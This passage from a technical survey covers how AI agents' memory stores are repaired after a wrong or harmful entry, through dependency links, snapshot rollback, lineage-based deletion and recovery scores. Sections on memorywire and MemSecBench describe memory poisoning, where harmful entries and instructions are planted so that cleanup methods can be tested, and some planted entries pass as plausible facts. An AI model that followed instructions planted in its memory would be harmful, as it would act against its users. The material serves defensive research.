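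*MemTX* (2026) presents a similar system, which revokes false beliefs and sets aside summaries and shared copies until it can rebuild them from surviving sources. Real provenance records will have gaps, and the paper acknowledges that the system cannot repair a derived entry if it never recorded the derivation.

### Repair with inferred dependencies

Few agents record what each memory depends on, so a system may have to work out these dependencies from old conversations. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, have a model propose links and then test each one by asking whether the later entry would still hold if the earlier one no longer did and everything else stayed the same. For example, an assistant might record that a user is free on Friday afternoon and conclude that a 3 p.m. review is feasible. If the user then mentions a Friday flight,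 that conclusion loses its basis even though nobody has mentioned the review.

The StateGraph system withdraws an entry only if the entry has no independent support and strictly depends on something that has failed. This is essentially Doyle's rule applied to links that a model has guessed. On 50 constructed cases, StateGraph had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 79.5% for finding the affected entries, compared with 64.3% for the paper's version of CUPMem. The lead was larger for chains of three or more steps, at 75.1% against 49.1%.

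Without the check for independent support, the rate of wrongly withdrawn entries rose from 5.2% to 21.0%. But StateGraph scored only 61.7% for finding links. It could score higher for identifying affected entries because a missing link lowers that score only if it changes an entry's status. The experiment was small and had no significance tests, and the surviving records don't show how many times Wang and colleagues ran each version.

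A link between a conclusion and its evidence is easier to record when the agent first draws the conclusion. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that check that software packages, datasets and similar items are valid before publishing them. An agent might save "this library passed verification". The library passed partly because the key used to sign one of its components was valid. Many sessions later, a user mentions that someone has revoked the key. The saved entry was true when the agent wrote it, but it doesn't mention the key, so a search for entries about the key may not find it.

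Their system, Tether, has a model record the exact versions that each verdict depends on while that information is still in view. Before an agent reads a verdict, ordinary code checks whether anything it depends on has failed anywhere in the store. If so, the agent sees the verdict as unsettled and can run the check again. The table shows results from 720 publishing requests in simulated histories, using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. The middle column covers items that were invalid because something they depended on had failed.

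| Memory | Invalid items published | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 4.05 |
| Separate facts without links | 61.9% | 1.08 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 2.01 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 3.45 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

A-Mem was fairly safe mainly because the agent kept repeating checks. A cruder method, which withdrew every earlier verdict after any failure, was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. Tether's links therefore reduced unnecessary checks as well as mistakes.

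Tether's results depend heavily on complete links. In the main test, users stated the relationships in the same session as the verification, and the model recorded 99.8% of them. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues moved some of the relationships to another session.

| When the user stated the relationship | Links recorded | Invalid items published |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the verification | 100% | 0.6% |
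| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

The agent published 1 of 370 invalid items when the full chain was recorded, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing. Tether also did worse with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which published 30% of the invalid items in the main set of histories. Wang and colleagues recommend that an agent check everything if its links may be incomplete and even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

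A repair can also introduce errors of its own. Tether works out which verdicts to withdraw each time an agent reads them. When another version saved the withdrawn status in the store instead, the share of invalid items published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. The model read these saved statuses when it later updated the memory, although no user or tool had stated them, and it left more failed items marked as valid.

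### Rebuilding the affected entries

Withdrawing a wrong entry stops the agent from using it again, but the agent may still need a correct version. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and repair separately. Its simulated assistants stored conclusions such as a list of a user's important contacts, defined as people with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The user then changed the definition.

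One version of the memory never detected the change, and 7.5% of the affected values it supplied were right. Another detected nearly every change and used a model to work out the values again, but only 6.7% were right. Across several kinds of change, four small open models correctly rebuilt at most 25% of the values that depended on such definitions, while ordinary code written for each rule got at least 91% right.

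Programs the models wrote closed most of this gap, and a Claude model came close to the exact calculation when it could see all the relevant records. When a value follows a fixed rule, saving a program to calculate it may be safer than having a small model derive it again. A lesson such as "skip the refund test" doesn't follow a fixed rule, so someone has to judge the evidence again.

### Restoring an earlier snapshot

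If memories have no dependency links, an operator can still restore the whole store to an earlier date. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves a complete snapshot of the store after every change. A user can ask in ordinary language to undo something, and the system finds the matching version. The agent is then meant to answer questions and write summaries as if the later information had never arrived.

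Restoring the memory store to its state before the mistake removes every entry derived from it, including those whose origin no one recorded, as long as the operator knows when the mistake entered. But it also removes everything useful the agent has learned since. Suppose the agent saved the refund note on day 10 and added five entries a day until the operator discovered the mistake on day 100. Going back to day 10 removes about 450 later entries. If 12 of them came from the note, the agent also loses about 438 unrelated ones.

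The engineer could check the lost entries and restore the good ones, but would then have to decide which ones came from the note, which the snapshot was meant to make unnecessary. Rollback is most useful when someone notices the error quickly. Lin and colleagues add that rollback has to respect later decisions about privacy and access. An old snapshot may contain personal information that a user has since asked the operator to delete.

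### How far a deletion reaches

Complete links between memories and their sources can also make a deletion too broad. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) presents LinEra, a system for people who want an agent to forget something they told it. When someone deletes a source, LinEra makes every memory recorded as derived from it unreadable, even to a thief who later obtains the storage and the current encryption keys. LinEra counts everything in the model's input when it wrote a memory as a source of that memory, whether or not the model used it, so deleting a source can also make memories that didn't depend on it unreadable.

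In a test on ten long conversations, Lin and colleagues deleted 1% of the turns and compared two ways of writing memories. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the memories.

| What the model read at a time | Derived memories erased | Question-answering score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A whole session | 73.0% | 27.8 → 13.8 |
| Four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 → 30.7 |

A simple calculation helps explain the difference. If a memory has *k* source turns and the operator deletes a random fraction *f* of all turns, the chance that the memory loses at least one source is

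1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With *f* = 1% and *k* = 4, the calculated loss is 3.9%, close to the measured 3.8%. A loss of 73% corresponds to about 130 source turns per memory. The table shows scores from before the system rebuilt any memories. *Forget the Lineage* reports that writing memories from smaller inputs sharply reduces the damage, as does rebuilding them from surviving sources.

This conflicts with one way of improving lessons. In the puzzle experiments on consolidation, GPT-5.4 did better when it received 32 puzzles at a time instead of one. Those larger batches would also give each lesson more sources, so deleting one bad record would affect more of the store. An operator could limit the damage by checking, as StateGraph does, whether each entry needs the deleted source, but a model making that check will sometimes be wrong. For an honest mistake, marking the affected entries for review may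 be enough. LinEra has to make them unreadable because its purpose is privacy.

### Scoring a recovery

A good cleanup removes the bad entries, keeps the good ones and prevents the bad ones from coming back. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, combines these aims into one score:

recovery = [2*EU* / (*E* + *U*)] × *R*

*E* measures how much of the bad material is gone, *U* how much useful memory remains, and *R* how well the store resists the bad material's return. All three run from 0 to 1. The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of *E* and *U*, which is low if either is low. If a cleanup removes every bad entry but keeps only 20% of the useful memory, the harmonic mean is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.60. The score is zero both for doing nothing, which leaves *E* at zero, and for emptying the store, which reduces *U* to zero.

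*R* multiplies the result because a thorough cleanup achieves little if the mistake returns, which can happen when a model draws new lessons from old logs. With *E* and *U* both at 0.9 and *R* at 0.5, the score is only 0.45. In their survey of 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found few that tested the repair of derived entries, or whether a repair lasted once the agent started learning again.

Munirathinam planted 30 harmful entries in a memory store and compared seven cleanup methods. Removing entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. A set of detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing, because most of the planted entries looked like plausible facts. No automatic method could remove a harmful instruction from inside a correct entry without destroying the correct part. Munirathinam's own tool sets such entries aside for a person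 to review.

These scores should be read with caution because Munirathinam created both the benchmark and the memory format, including the source field that the best method relied on. The planted entries also came mostly from sources that the operator already distrusted. An honest mistake instead comes from the agent itself, and removing everything the agent wrote would empty much of the store. Recording a more precise source, such as the session or the original log, would be more useful. If the engineer knew which session had produced the refund note, they could remove only that session's entries and the entries derived from them.

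Agents also had trouble keeping the good entries in *MemSecBench* (2026), another benchmark with planted entries. They removed the bad entries in 86.3% of cases but kept the good ones in only 62.5%, and they did both in 56.1%. An operator who checks only whether the bad entry is gone would therefore overestimate how often the repair worked.

### Do models drop unsupported conclusions?

An agent might not need dependency links if its model could reconsider its conclusions whenever it learned that a premise was false. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this with ten open models. In the simplest task, the model chose the candidate who had priority or, if no one did, the candidate with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. B is the right choice, and remains so after the user withdraws its priority, because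 it has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate had the highest score, so the model should have changed its answer after the withdrawal.

All the models' initial answers to this task were right. The table shows their average accuracy after the withdrawal, along with results for a task about tracking events in short stories (bAbI) and two about logic.

| Task | Answer should stay the same | Answer should change |
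|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Short stories (bAbI) | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 42.3% |

On three of the four tasks, the models did worse when they should have kept their answer than when they should have changed it. They often abandoned a conclusion after losing one reason for it, even when other evidence still supported it. In the payment case, a model that did this would drop the log guideline along with the refund lesson. Some of the errors in the logic tasks arose because the models often got the initial answer wrong, with accuracy of only 63.1% and 52.7%.

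When the answer should have stayed the same, reasoning briefly before answering raised accuracy on the candidate task from 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence helped much less in these cases, adding an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks. Training on one task produced large gains on that task but only weak gains on others. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, so stronger systems may do better.

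In the tests of Tether, the agent made the opposite mistake. When the memory held only separate facts, the agent's input sometimes contained both an outdated verdict and a record of the underlying failure. The agent decided on 318 such items without a new check and still published 199 of them. In Park and colleagues' test, the user explicitly withdrew a reason that the model had just relied on, whereas in the publishing test the agent itself had to connect the failure to the verdict. Models may therefore give up too much after a direct correction and too little after an indirect one. Storing the links between conclusions and their reasons outside the model would help with both problems, because ordinary code could then determine which conclusions still have support.

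### What no purge can reach

Even a perfect repair of the memory store doesn't undo the agent's past actions. If the payment agent approved a faulty release, some customers may not have received their refunds. ChronoMem doesn't try to undo effects outside the memory. MemTX reverses actions where it can and logs the rest as irreversible, but it uses a fixed classification of which kinds of action are reversible. A refund may be reversible only until the payment settles, and MemTX doesn't model that change.

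Good records can still help people deal with the consequences. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's outside commitments should stay traceable to the stored information that authorised them. With such a record, the engineer could list every release the agent approved while the refund note was in its input, then run the missing test on each.

Repairing the memory store also doesn't fix copies of the release script in other projects, and a bill of materials may not list those copies. Customers may already be running software that the agent never tested properly.

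If a developer has trained a model on the agent's logs, the mistake may also be in the model's weights. *Forget the Lineage* leaves open how to connect deleting a memory from storage with removing it from the weights. The developer could take a version of the model from before that training and retrain it without the affected logs, but this may be expensive.
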